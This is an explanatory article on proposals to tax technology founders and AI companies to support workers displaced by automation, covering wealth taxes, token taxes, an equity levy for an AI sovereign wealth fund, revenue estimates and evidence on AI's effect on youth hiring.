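# Taxing technology founders' wealth to support workers displaced by automation

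## What is being proposed, and why aim at technology founders?

Proposals to tax technology founders for the benefit of displaced workers would raise taxes on the owners of technology companies, or on the companies themselves, and spend the money on retraining, income support, public jobs or a shorter working week. A displaced worker is someone who loses a job because the employer automates the work or no longer needs it done. The proposals are part of a wider debate about who should gain from automation. Interest in them has grown since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. The boom in artificial intelligence (AI) has since made a small number of owners extremely rich, while many workers fear for their jobs. Most of the current proposals come from the United States.

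Many of the taxes that politicians aim at founders would reserve no money for displaced workers. In California, unions gathered more than 1.5 million signatures for a one-time 5% tax on billionaires' wealth, which voters rejected in November 2026. The unions wanted the money for health care, education and food assistance, as Axios reported in *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks*. Unless a law reserves a tax's revenue for a named purpose, which is called earmarking, the money goes into the general budget and legislators can spend it as they like.

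### What the proposals would tax

Some proposals would tax founders' own fortunes through a net wealth tax, which is charged on what a person owns minus what they owe, whether or not they sell anything. California's measure would have imposed the tax once, while Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Ro Khanna want to tax billionaires every year. The source of the fortune doesn't matter, so a hedge-fund manager would pay on the same terms as the founder of an AI laboratory.

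Other proposals would give the state part of the company. Under an equity levy, a company pays its tax in newly issued shares instead of cash. If a company with 100 shares issues 25 new ones to the state, the state owns a fifth of it, and the stake of a founder with 20 shares falls from 20% to 16%. The state could then place the shares in a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund whose returns go to public spending or to citizens. Sanders has proposed a one-time 50% tax of this general kind on the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

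A token tax is a tax on AI use, measured in tokens, the small units of text or data that a model processes. Three House Democrats, Greg Casar, Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee, introduced a bill in August 2026 that would tax AI companies on either their tokens or their AI revenue, at rates that rise with unemployment, as Osmonbekov reported in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026). The idea has some support in the industry. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, has called for a tax on tokens and robots. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested a 3% tax on the revenue from using models, and Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company would pay 10% on its token use. Unlike a wealth tax, a token tax applies only to AI, but AI companies can pass some of it on to customers through higher prices, so founders may bear only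 part of it.

Finally, a windfall tax is an extra tax on profits that lawmakers judge to come from luck, market power or public decisions rather than the firm's effort. Governments have mostly used such taxes on energy producers and privatised utilities. Applying one to AI companies would mean deciding how much of a company's profit comes from factors such as a shortage of advanced chips, and how much from the skill of its engineers.

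### What the money would pay for

The House bill on tokens and revenue would pay for public jobs in areas such as housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. To support workers displaced by AI, Senator Ron Wyden wants to use part of the revenue from a new excise tax and from changes to how data centres are taxed. OpenAI published a broader list in April 2026: a public wealth fund, taxes on AI-driven returns and on automated labour, and a four-day working week.

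Income support can take several forms. Unemployment benefit replaces part of a lost wage while a person looks for work. Wage insurance covers part of the gap when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. If someone moves from a $60,000 job to a $40,000 one, a scheme that covers half the gap pays $10,000 a year. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and Tesla, wants the federal government to send everyone a "universal high income", on the theory that robots will produce enough growth to prevent inflation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, long favoured a universal basic income and now prefers to give people access to AI computing power.

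Some proposals to help workers involve no new tax. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler have proposed a tax credit for companies that train their staff in AI skills. It would cover 30% of the cost, up to $2,500 per employee each year, a limit an employer would reach by spending about $8,300 on one person. The credit would reduce federal revenue, so someone else would have to cover the cost, and it would help people who still have an employer rather than those who have lost their jobs.

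### Why income tax reaches founders lightly

A founder's wealth consists mainly of shares, which can rise in value for decades without paying their owner anything. Income tax applies to money a person receives, so it normally doesn't cover unrealised gains, which are increases in the value of assets the owner has not sold.

A hypothetical founder in California owns shares that cost almost nothing to acquire and rose from $9 billion to $10 billion over the past year. The founder receives a $1 salary from the company and covers living costs with a $100 million bank loan secured by some of the shares. The table applies the top federal rate on long-term gains (23.8%, including a surcharge on investment income) and California's top rate (13.3%), and leaves out smaller deductions.

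| Event | Amount | Tax due |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | $1 | A few cents of payroll tax |
| Rise in the value of the shares | $1 billion | None |
| Loan against the shares | $100 million | None |
| Sale of shares instead of the loan | $100 million | $23.8 million federal, $13.3 million state |
| One-time 5% net wealth tax | $9.9 billion ($10 billion minus the loan) | $495 million |

The loan is not taxed as income because the founder has to pay it back. At 5% interest it costs $5 million a year, compared with $37.1 million in tax on a sale. If the founder keeps the shares until death, the heirs can treat the market value on that day as their purchase price, so no one pays income tax on the gain made during the founder's lifetime. Estate tax, at up to 40%, may still apply. An unmarried employee earning $100,000 pays about $21,000 a year in federal income and payroll taxes. The founder in the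 example is an extreme case, since many founders sell shares regularly and pay tax when they do. But founders can decide when to be taxed by choosing when to sell, which the employee cannot do with wages.

The $495 million is an upper limit. Economists who estimate the yield of a wealth tax first subtract an avoidance rate, the share of the taxable base that disappears through legal planning, evasion or undervaluation. With an avoidance rate of 20%, the founder would pay $396 million.

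They count departures separately. A person owes a one-time tax only if they live in the place on a set day, called the residency date. A founder who leaves California also stops paying the state's income tax, so analysts compare the one-time gain with the later losses using net present value, which is what a stream of future gains and losses is worth today, with later years counting for less. Suppose the founder would otherwise have sold $100 million of shares every year and paid the state $13.3 million each time. If money a year away is worth about 5% less than money now, that endless stream of payments is worth $13.3 million ÷ 0.05, or $266 million, today. If the founder pays the full $495 million and then moves to Texas, California comes out $229 million ahead. If the founder moves before the residency date, the state collects none of the one-time tax and is $266 million worse off.

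### The argument that joins founders to displaced workers

Supporters argue that automation moves income from workers to owners, and that the owners should therefore pay for the workers' adjustment. When a company replaces staff with software, some of the wages it saves become its own profit and some go to the developer that sells the AI. Shareholders own both companies, and founders often own the largest blocks of shares. Jacobs has warned of "the biggest wealth transfer in history from the bottom to the top" if Congress does nothing. Governments would also lose wage taxes just as more people needed help. Gates argues that the current system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines", since an employer pays payroll tax on a worker but none on a robot.

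Amodei has made a more self-interested case to his fellow billionaires. In a January 2026 essay quoted by Axios, he urged them to support a well-designed tax on AI wealth because otherwise "they'll inevitably get a bad version designed by a mob". Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, doubts that higher taxes on people like him would do much for anyone else. He said that even doubling his own tax bill is "not going to help that teacher in Queens", and proposed instead that the lower-earning half of Americans pay no federal income tax. Whether the extra tax would help the teacher depends on how the government spends it, which is why earmarking matters so much to this debate.

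The argument has weaker points than the one Bezos picked. When a bank automates its call centre, AI founders gain, but so do the bank's shareholders, and its customers if fees fall. A tax on AI founders misses the shareholders and customers. Share prices also reflect expected future profits, so a wealth tax could fall due years before AI displaced any workers, or even if it never did. Supporters can avoid these problems by saying simply that billionaires can afford to pay more. That reason holds whatever AI does to jobs, but it does not give displaced workers a stronger claim to the money than the hospitals and schools that California's unions had in mind.

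### Whether AI is displacing workers yet

The case for help therefore depends a good deal on how many workers AI has displaced, and so far the figures are small. AI was a stated factor in 54,694 US job losses in 2025, about 5% of the more than 1.1 million cuts that employers announced, according to the office of Congresswoman Valerie Foushee in *Reps. Foushee, Casar Introduce AI Workforce Impact Study Act* (2026). The count relies on publicly stated reasons, and an employer may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or may not mention AI when it played a part. The bill that Foushee's office announced would order Congress's audit agency to produce a better estimate.

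Payroll records provide firmer evidence. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, found no sign of economy-wide job losses from AI in data from the American payroll company ADP. Their full paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2026), covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026. It rose by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, meaning those whose tasks language models could most readily do or speed up.

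Young workers fared worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Their employment in exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). About half of that gap comes from the fall in exposed occupations, and the other half from growth elsewhere. The gap was 15% a year earlier. It appears mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than assist with them, and there is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

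Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their data cannot show whether AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they allow for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller effect than ADP's records do. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) rejected an earlier version of the result as a flawed diagnosis. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler offer remote work as a rival explanation. They studied 243 million records of new hires in four English-speaking countries and found that the AI effect largely disappeared once they separated it from the effect of working from home, as HCAMag reported in *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs*. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Lambert and Schindler's remote work data as a check, the gap remained. It has also kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which counts against the view that expensive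 credit explains it.

Evidence from France looks similar. The Banque de France's *Generative AI*, published in October 2026, reports that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, hiring of people aged 21 to 29 fell 28% in the most exposed occupations and 7.5% in the least exposed, or about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year in the exposed jobs. But young people in the exposed occupations also left permanent jobs 23% less often, and firms that use AI heavily employ no fewer people overall than other firms. Fewer departures mean fewer openings, so the fall in hiring overstates the fall in jobs.

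By contrast, a November 2026 Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI was to blame for the decline in youth hiring, MoneySense reported in *Little evidence AI to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to a Head Topics news report on the study that month. The Bank of Canada did find that unemployment risk had risen since 2019 in occupations highly exposed to AI. It attributed the rise to difficulty finding work, since workers in those occupations lost or left jobs about as often as anyone else.

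The American, French and Bank of Canada studies all find the change in hiring rather than dismissals. This is a problem for the proposals, because a graduate whom nobody hires has not lost a job and so is not a displaced worker. Wage insurance would pay that graduate nothing, because there is no earlier wage to compare with, and a retraining scheme for laid-off workers would exclude the graduate too. Public jobs could help if the rules admitted first-time workers. The House bill's higher tax rates would take effect only if national unemployment rose above 5%, and a hiring squeeze on people in their early twenties could last for years without raising unemployment that far.

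## How would an annual wealth tax on billionaires work, and what would it raise?

In March 2026, Bernie Sanders and Ro Khanna proposed a federal net wealth tax of 5% a year on anyone worth more than $1 billion. *The Make Billionaires Pay Their Fair Share Act* (2026), from Sanders' office, counts 938 such people, who own $8.2 trillion between them. The tax would pay for benefits open to most Americans whatever happens to their jobs, so it avoids the question of who counts as a displaced worker. As Angelo (2026) pointed out in *Bernie Sanders’ billionaire tax would soak about 900 people*, the bill faced steep odds because Republicans controlled both houses of Congress. But the dispute over how much it would raise applies to any annual tax on founders' fortunes.

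### How the tax would work

The tax would apply to a billionaire's worldwide net wealth on the last day of each year. Congress Docket's summary of the *Make Billionaires Pay Their Fair Share Act* lists rules against splitting up a fortune. A married couple would count as one taxpayer, so two spouses with $900 million each would owe the tax. The total would also include the assets of children under 18 and assets in a grantor trust, a trust whose creator the law still treats as the owner. The $1 billion threshold would rise with inflation after 2026. The tax would be due with the income tax return the following spring.

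The Treasury would set up a national registry of assets, covering bank accounts, listed shares, stakes in private businesses, digital assets and real estate. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would have to audit at least half of the taxpayers subject to the tax every year and would receive 1% of the revenue for enforcement. Based on the sponsors' revenue estimate, that is about $3.7 billion a year, or nearly $4 million for each billionaire. Private companies would be difficult to value even with that much money.

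Billionaires could not avoid the tax by moving abroad, because the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live. Those who gave up citizenship would face a one-time charge of 60% of their net wealth. A 5% annual tax would take about 18 years to leave a fortune 60% smaller than it would otherwise have been (0.95^18 ≈ 0.40). Renouncing citizenship would therefore save money only for someone who expected the tax to last longer than that.

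### The whole fortune, or only the part above $1 billion?

Published accounts of the bill differ on what the 5% tax applies to. InvestmentNews' *Bernie Sanders' latest billionaire tax proposal faces familiar questions* (2026) describes a tax on net assets above $1 billion. Kiplinger's *Could a New Billionaire Tax Plan Put $3,000 in Your Pocket?* does too, but then gives a tax of $500 million on a $10 billion fortune, which is 5% of the full amount.

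The evidence suggests that the 5% tax would apply to a billionaire's whole fortune, not only the part above $1 billion. We Vote Project and PRIA, two services that track legislation, have each published a provision-by-provision summary of the bill. Both describe a 5% tax on the net value of a liable person's assets, with the $1 billion line deciding only who is liable, although PRIA's short overview uses the phrase "above $1 billion". The Tax Foundation, a Washington research group that generally favours lower taxes, also reads the bill as a tax on the whole fortune. So do the economists whose revenue estimate the sponsors use, since they apply the 5% to all of the billionaires' wealth. The amounts that Sanders' office published for individual founders don't settle the question, because the two readings give nearly the same result for very large fortunes. Elon Musk, with $833 billion, would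 owe about $42 billion on either one.

Whether the tax applies to the whole fortune or only the part above the threshold matters more for smaller fortunes. A founder worth $2 billion would owe $100 million in the first case and $50 million in the second. Exempting the first $1 billion of each of the 938 fortunes would take $938 billion out of the tax base and lower the estimated yield by about $42 billion a year.

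Taxing the whole fortune also creates a cliff. Someone with exactly $1 billion owes nothing, while someone with $1.04 billion owes $52 million and would end up richer by giving $40 million to charity to reach the threshold. Giving away the excess would likewise beat paying the tax for any fortune up to about $1.053 billion. In the Tax Foundation's *How Much Revenue Would Senator Sanders’ Wealth Tax Proposal Really Raise?*, Watson and Durante expect taxpayers to keep their reported wealth just below the line. The direct revenue loss would be small, since most of the money is in much larger fortunes, but a billionaire with many private assets could use a low valuation to escape the tax altogether.

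### What the money would pay for

Sanders' office attached a cost to each use of the revenue:

| Use | Cost |
|---|---|
| Reversing cuts to Medicaid and the Affordable Care Act, which help people to get health care | $1.1 trillion |
| One-time payments of $3,000 per person in households with incomes of $150,000 or less | $959 billion |
| Building and repairing 7 million affordable homes | $856 billion |
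| Limiting child care costs to 7% of a family's income | $700 billion |
| Home care through Medicaid for older and disabled people | $300 billion |
| Dental, vision and hearing cover in Medicare, the health programme for people over 65 | $290 billion |
| A minimum salary of $60,000 for public school teachers | $152 billion |
| Total | About $4.36 trillion |

The total, plus the 1% for enforcement, uses up the $4.4 trillion that the sponsors expect over ten years. The $3,000 payments would go out in the first year and cost $959 billion. The sponsors estimate that the tax would raise about $369 billion that year, so the government would have to borrow the difference.

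Almost none of the spending is specific to displaced workers. The bill contains no retraining programme, wage insurance, increase in unemployment benefit or public jobs scheme. Some of its general provisions would help people who lose their jobs. Parents could keep subsidised child care while they train or look for work, and larger health insurance subsidies would help people who lose their employer's cover. The $3,000 payment would be made only once, and a laid-off worker would receive the same amount as someone with the same income and a secure job.

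### Where the $4.4 trillion comes from

The estimate is the work of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, economists at the University of California, Berkeley, who have also helped to design wealth taxes. In a letter to Sanders, Saez and Zucman (2026) took their figures for billionaires' wealth from *Forbes* magazine and used a short formula:

First-year revenue = tax rate × taxable wealth × (1 − avoidance rate)

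A 5% tax on the billionaires' wealth, which was $8,189 billion at the start of 2026, would raise $409 billion before avoidance. Saez and Zucman assumed an avoidance rate of 10%, which leaves $368.5 billion, or about 1.2% of US national output. Watson and Durante quote the figure as $367 billion. Switzerland's wealth tax raises a similar share of national output, but from far more people.

They multiplied the first year's revenue by 12 rather than 10 to get a ten-year total of $4.4 trillion, because they assume taxable wealth would grow by 4% a year, in line with the economy. To justify that rate, they point out that the fortunes of the richest 400 or so Americans grew by 6.5% a year after inflation between 1982 and 2025, about five percentage points faster than average family income. A 5% tax would offset that difference, so they assume billionaires' wealth would grow at the same pace as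 the economy.

Saez and Zucman were more cautious three weeks later, when they estimated the revenue from a wealth tax proposed by Senator Elizabeth Warren. Her bill would charge 2% on wealth above $50 million and 3% above $1 billion. In their letter to Warren, Saez and Zucman (2026) also considered a 6% rate on billionaires, and assumed that it would slow the growth of billionaires' taxable wealth from 4% to 1% a year. That is a slowdown of one percentage point for each point of tax above 3%. If the same rule applied to the Sanders bill, billionaires' taxable wealth would grow by 2% a year and the tax would raise about $4.0 trillion over ten years.

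### How much wealth would escape the tax?

Revenue depends more on the avoidance rate than on the growth rate, and estimates of the avoidance rate vary widely. Watson and Durante use a semi-elasticity of −8, meaning each percentage point of wealth tax shrinks reported wealth by roughly 8%. A 5% tax would therefore shrink it by 1 − e^(−8 × 0.05), or about 33%, reducing the first year's revenue to about $274 billion and the ten-year total to $3.3 trillion.

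The figure of 8% per point is close to Saez and Zucman's own. For Warren's bill, they averaged the results of four studies and got 8% for each point of tax, which they used to justify a 15% avoidance rate for a 2% tax. The same average would imply an avoidance rate between 33% and 40% for the Sanders tax, depending on whether the effect compounds. They assumed 10%, reasoning that the IRS could audit thoroughly because the tax would apply to only about 1,000 people, whereas Warren's would apply to 260,000 households. That is a real difference, but no country has tested it at such a high rate. The highest wealth tax rate in a developed country is Spain's, at 3.5%.

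The four studies differ on how much a wealth tax reduces reported wealth. According to Saez and Zucman, a 1% tax lowers it by less than 1% in Sweden and Denmark, by 2% to 3% in Colombia, and by 23% to 34% in Switzerland. Without Switzerland, the average would be a little over 1%, and a 5% tax would lose only about 6% of its base. Saez and Zucman regard the Swiss result as an outlier because it is extrapolated from very small changes in tax rates, and because Swiss banks do not report their customers' assets to the tax authorities, which makes it easier to hide wealth. In Sweden and Denmark, banks and other institutions did report them.

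Janet Holtzblatt of the Tax Policy Center, a non-partisan research group in Washington, takes a less favourable view of the evidence. She writes in *Analysis of Wealth Tax Option* (2024) that a 1% tax reduced reported wealth by between 8% and 43% across the countries that researchers have studied, and by 9% to 11% in Denmark. Her Danish figures are far higher than Saez and Zucman's, probably because theirs cover only avoidance and evasion, while hers also reflect slower saving over many years. A team at the London School of Economics reviewed the same research and expected a 1% tax in Britain to reduce reported wealth by 7% to 17%.

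Holtzblatt's memo covers a 5% tax rate, which would apply to wealth between $50 million and $250 million. The Tax Policy Center's usual rule would produce an avoidance rate of 20% in the first year and 40% by the tenth. Holtzblatt judged that there must be a limit to how much people can hide, so she capped avoidance at 12% in the first year, rising to 24% by the fifth. With 24% avoidance, the Sanders tax would raise about $3.7 trillion over ten years.

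American technology founders are more like rich Danes than rich Swiss in that listed companies disclose their founders' large holdings and the stock market prices them every day. A founder can't plausibly tell the IRS that such shares are worth half their market price. Founders of private companies have much more room to argue for a low valuation. Founders of both kinds of company can use debt, gifts and foundations to reduce their taxable wealth unless Congress closes those gaps.

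Kyle Pomerleau, a tax scholar at the American Enterprise Institute, a right-leaning think tank, gives the lowest estimate, $2.3 trillion. The Sanders tax would raise $4.9 trillion with no avoidance, so his estimate implies that a little over half the potential revenue would be lost. He says the official estimate "ignores baseline avoidance due to existing taxes", as Columbia Gorge News reported. He argues that people who already hide an asset from the income tax will not report it for a wealth tax. Holtzblatt similarly assumes that people would under-report an asset at the same rate as they now under-report the income from it. Americans accurately report about 96% of interest and dividends, because banks send the IRS their own records, but only about 82% of capital gains and less than half of sole proprietors' income.

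How much this lowers the estimate depends on what *Forbes* counted. Hidden assets that *Forbes* missed were never part of the $8.2 trillion, so subtracting them would count the loss twice. If *Forbes* counted an asset but a trust keeps it off the owner's tax return, the estimate should be lower. Shares in listed companies are hard to hide from *Forbes* or the tax authorities, which suggests that Pomerleau's objection applies more to inherited and private wealth than to the largest technology fortunes.

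Other effects could lower or raise total revenue. People who report less wealth tend to report less income from it too, so the government collects less income tax. Holtzblatt's estimates include this loss, but Saez and Zucman's formula does not. Watson and Durante add that billionaires might spend more and invest less, because the wealth tax wouldn't apply to money they had already spent. But founders who sold shares to pay the wealth tax would owe capital gains tax on the sale, which would bring in extra money.

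| Estimate | Avoidance rate | First year | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saez and Zucman | 10% | $369 billion | $4.4 trillion |
| Formula with Holtzblatt's later-year rate | 24% | $311 billion | $3.7 trillion |
| Watson and Durante | 33% | $274 billion | $3.3 trillion |
| Pomerleau | About 53% (implied) | $192 billion (implied) | $2.3 trillion |

A total between $3 trillion and $4 trillion fits the evidence better than either extreme. The 10% rate depends on an audit effort that no tax agency has attempted, and the 33% rate depends on an average dominated by one disputed Swiss study. If the total falls in that range, the bill would spend at least several hundred billion dollars more than it raises.

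### Why 5% can be a heavy tax or a light one

A 5% rate sounds low next to income tax rates, but it applies to the whole fortune rather than to the year's gain. How heavy it is depends on how fast the fortune grows. If a founder starts the year with $10 billion and pays the tax on the year-end value, the results are as follows:

| Return during the year | Value before tax | Tax | Value after tax | Tax as a share of the gain |
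|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $10.5 billion | $525 million | $9.98 billion | 105% |
| 15% | $11.5 billion | $575 million | $10.93 billion | 38% |
| 22% | $12.2 billion | $610 million | $11.59 billion | 28% |
| −20% | $8 billion | $400 million | $7.6 billion | No gain to tax |

Watson and Durante emphasise the case of a 5% return, which the tax would take entirely. Supporters can point to 2025, when the total wealth of American billionaires grew by 22%, after rises of 28% in 2024 and 20% in 2023. Those totals include people who had just joined the list, so they overstate the growth of a typical fortune. The long-run average of 6.5% after inflation is a better guide, and at that rate the tax would take most of the real gain. Saez and Zucman calculate that over 15 years the tax would leave a billionaire with about half the wealth they would otherwise have had. They present this as a benefit because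 they want to reduce billionaires' power as well as raise money.

The tax is therefore an imprecise way to capture gains from AI, because a founder whose shares rise sharply in the AI boom would pay a smaller share of the year's gain than one whose company is growing slowly.

### What happens when technology shares fall

The yield rises and falls with share prices. In 2021 Saez and Zucman estimated that Warren's tax would raise $3 trillion over ten years, according to The American Prospect's *Billionaire Wealth Has Doubled So Far This Decade* (2026). In 2026 they estimated $6.17 trillion for nearly the same design. Most of the increase comes from the growth of large fortunes, though inflation explains part of it. The wealth of American billionaires alone rose from $3.5 trillion in 2019 to $8.2 trillion at the end of 2025.

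Prices could just as easily fall, and a few people would account for much of the lost revenue. Based on figures from Sanders' office, five technology founders (Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Larry Page of Google) together own $1.71 trillion, about a fifth of all billionaire wealth. If their fortunes halved while everyone else's wealth held steady, the tax would raise about $38 billion a year less, a drop of a tenth. Such fortunes can change quickly. Musk's rose from about $745 billion at the end of 2025 to $833 billion in early March 2026, a difference of more than $4 billion in tax.

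Share prices could also fall between the valuation date and the payment date. A founder with $10 billion on 31 December would owe $500 million in April. If the shares fell by 40% in between, the founder would owe the same amount on a fortune of $6 billion, an effective rate of 8.3%. The state would still collect the full tax that year but would collect much less the next.

Volatile revenue suits one-off spending better than permanent programmes. The Sanders bill would commit about $86 billion a year to housing for ten years, and the government would have to borrow or cut other spending if the tax fell short. If AI companies prosper by replacing workers, share prices and tax revenue would rise along with displaced workers' need for help. But if the AI boom ends in a crash and a recession, layoffs would rise as tax revenue fell.

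### Warren, Newsom and Gates

Warren's bill would tax many more people at lower rates. The founder in the previous section, who has $9.9 billion after debts, would owe about $286 million a year under her plan and $495 million under the Sanders bill. Hers would still raise more in total, about $514 billion in the first year, because the wealth above $50 million adds up to nearly three times what billionaires own. By Saez and Zucman's figures, about three-fifths of that would come from households worth less than $1 billion, few of which include founders of AI companies. Her enforcement rules are a little looser. The *Ultra-Millionaire Tax Act*, from Sen. Elizabeth Warren's office, would require the IRS to audit at least 30% of taxpayers and would charge people who gave up their citizenship 40%.

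Warren has also linked a wealth tax to displaced workers more directly than Sanders and Khanna do in their bill. In a May 2026 article for *TIME*, reported by Common Dreams, she called for taxes on AI companies and a wider overhaul of the tax code, including a wealth tax. The money would pay for universal health care, free education, apprenticeships, "a new jobs guarantee" and stronger unemployment insurance. During her 2020 presidential campaign, she planned to spend the revenue from a similar tax on child care, free public colleges, student debt and health care. In either case, Congress could spend the money on other things unless the law earmarked it.

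California Governor Gavin Newsom opposed his state's one-time tax but called for a national one in June 2026. *Newsom calls for a national billionaires' tax* (Cooper, 2026) reports that he argued "the fight belongs at the federal level" because billionaires can move between states. He proposed a minimum tax on anyone worth more than $100 million, a ban on borrowing against shares to fund a luxurious life tax-free, and a public fund that would own a stake in the AI economy. Possible uses for the money included retraining, child care, college and health care.

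A minimum tax may work differently from the Sanders tax. Cooper describes Newsom's plan as a wealth tax, but the plan he reports has no stated rate or tax base. The Biden administration earlier proposed a minimum tax of 20% on income, including unrealised gains, with the same $100 million threshold. Under a tax like that, a founder whose $10 billion fortune grew by 5% would owe at most $100 million, and one whose fortune shrank would owe nothing on the shares. Khanna accused Newsom of being a "cheerleader for the billionaire class" for refusing to support the California tax, according to CPA Practice Advisor (2026).

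Bill Gates endorsed the principle of taxing billionaires in November 2026 but did not choose a design. He told the *Financial Times* that AI would require changes to tax systems, including "the ability to tax billionaires", and that governments could not expect philanthropy, "which is voluntary in nature, to be the safety net" (Pringle, 2026, *Bill Gates believes a billionaire's tax is the only option*). Gates has pledged virtually all of his own wealth, about $100 billion, to his foundation, which must spend it within 20 years. That averages $5 billion a year, and even on Pomerleau's estimate the Sanders tax would raise nearly 40 times as much.

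## How would a tax on AI companies themselves work?

Congress could tax AI companies instead of their founders. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI currently pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable (Ramzanali, 2026, *34 Ways to Tax AI*). Two bills from the summer of 2026 would reach these companies by taxing something other than profit. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would take half of each company's shares. A bill from Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs would take a small percentage of AI sales or of the value of AI use.

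### Paying with half the company

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate in June 2026. It would impose an equity levy on companies whose gross receipts from AI exceed $200 million a year. Each company would issue new shares to the Treasury until the government held 50% of its shares. These would go into a sovereign wealth fund.

To give the state half the company, a company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million, since issuing 50 million would give the state only a third. The table shows the effect on a company worth $50 billion whose founder owns a fifth of it.

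| | Before the levy | After the levy |
|---|---|---|
| Total shares | 100 million | 200 million |
| State's shares | None | 100 million (50%) |
| Founder's shares | 20 million (20%) | 20 million (10%) |
| Other owners' shares | 80 million (80%) | 80 million (40%) |
| Price per share | $500 | $250 |
| Value of the founder's stake | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| Value of the other owners' stake | $40 billion | $20 billion |

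The company has the same assets as before, so in this example it is still worth $50 billion. The founder loses $5 billion, about as much as Sanders' 5% wealth tax would take in 13 or 14 years if the founder's fortune didn't grow. But the other shareholders, who include employees and pension savers, lose $20 billion. Most of them would not owe a wealth tax on billionaires.

The levy would also reduce the founder's control. Many technology founders hold a class of shares with extra votes. The company would have to give the state shares in the same mix of classes that already exists, so a founder with 60% of the votes would drop to 30%, and the state would have 50%.

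The bill would require a company to give the state one new share for every share it issues to others, because otherwise it could shrink the state's stake by issuing more shares later. Suppose the company in the table then sells 10 million shares to investors. The state would receive another 10 million for free. Investors would expect this and pay about $238 a share instead of $250, so the sale would raise $2.38 billion. The state's holding would gain $1.19 billion in value, and the earlier private owners would lose the same amount. In effect, the state would get half of any money the company raises by selling new shares.

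The same rule applies to shares that employees receive as pay. Both effects matter for AI developers, which sell shares to finance their losses and offer shares to recruit researchers. A company that underpaid the levy would have to raise the state's stake to 60%.

### Which companies would pay

The bill would tax much more than OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the companies that news reports often present as its targets. It covers large AI data centres, chips and computers for those data centres, AI-driven robots, and models whose training took at least 10^25 computing operations. Nvidia, Tesla, Waymo and Dell would have to pay, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month*.

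The $200 million threshold creates a steeper cliff than the wealth tax does. A robotics company with receipts of $199 million would owe nothing, while one with $201 million would lose half its equity. Investors in a company approaching the threshold would have good reason to slow its growth.

Companies with both AI and other businesses would have to separate them within 90 days, and the state would take half of the AI business only. The separated AI company could not:

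- run any other kind of business, or invest in one or lend to it
- belong to an entity that has other businesses
- share directors or senior officers with a company outside AI
- enter a joint venture with a company outside AI

Alphabet, the owner of Google, could not put its AI models into a subsidiary, because Alphabet has non-AI businesses and so could not own it. It would probably have to give shares in the new company to its own shareholders. The two companies would then have to divide the engineers and data centres that serve both AI and ordinary products. Such a split usually takes a large company a year or more. The tax would be due at the 90-day deadline even if the split was unfinished, and the text does not specify what the state would take half of if no separate AI company existed by then.

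The ban on joint ventures seems to conflict with the aim of spreading AI's benefits. Read literally, it would stop an AI developer from forming a joint company with a drug maker to look for new medicines.

The bill also tries to stop companies escaping through an inversion, in which an American company becomes foreign for tax purposes by having a foreign company buy it. Existing law ignores the move if the American company's former shareholders own at least 80% of the foreign buyer. For AI companies, the bill would lower that threshold to anything over 50%. It would also apply to a company that kept its management and at least a quarter of its staff, payroll, assets or income in the United States. Companies with substantial business in the new country would be exempt. These rules apply to existing American companies, so they would not stop an entrepreneur from founding a new one abroad.

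### Seven commissioners with seats on every board

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI, inside the Treasury, would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would nominate its seven commissioners and the Senate would confirm them. Five seats would go to specialists, one each in labour, fund management, AI, privacy, and public safety or national security. No more than four commissioners could belong to the same party. Commissioners would serve for five years, could hold no financial interest in the companies, and could not work for any of them for five years after leaving.

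Sanders' office says the nominees would come from a bipartisan list. Under the bill, though, the Senate majority leader would write the lists for four seats and the Speaker of the House would write the lists for the other three. They would have to consult senior committee members from both parties about the specialist seats, but not about the chair or vice-chair. If one party controlled both chambers, its leaders would write all seven lists.

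The commission would place as many representatives on each company's board as its shares allowed. With half the votes, it could not outvote a united opposition, but it would usually win because some private shareholders never vote. Its representatives would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency.

Company directors normally have a legal duty to act in the interests of the company and its shareholders. The bill would override that duty for the state's representatives. They could pursue the five goals even where this hurt the company financially, and no one could sue them for it. Reason objects that a business that acts against its own financial interests can hardly stay profitable, and that the fund would then fail. Solvency is one of the five goals, but that answers the objection only in part, because a company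 can be solvent and still earn too little to pay a dividend.

Sanders treats control as a separate purpose of the bill. He told reporters that board members could work to stop decisions that might cause widespread job losses, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). That would give the commission some indirect influence over automation. If a bank replaces its call-centre staff with software, the decision belongs to the bank's board, where the state would have no seat. The commission could press the AI developer not to sell the software, but that might help a competitor.

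### A dividend of $1,000, if the cash exists

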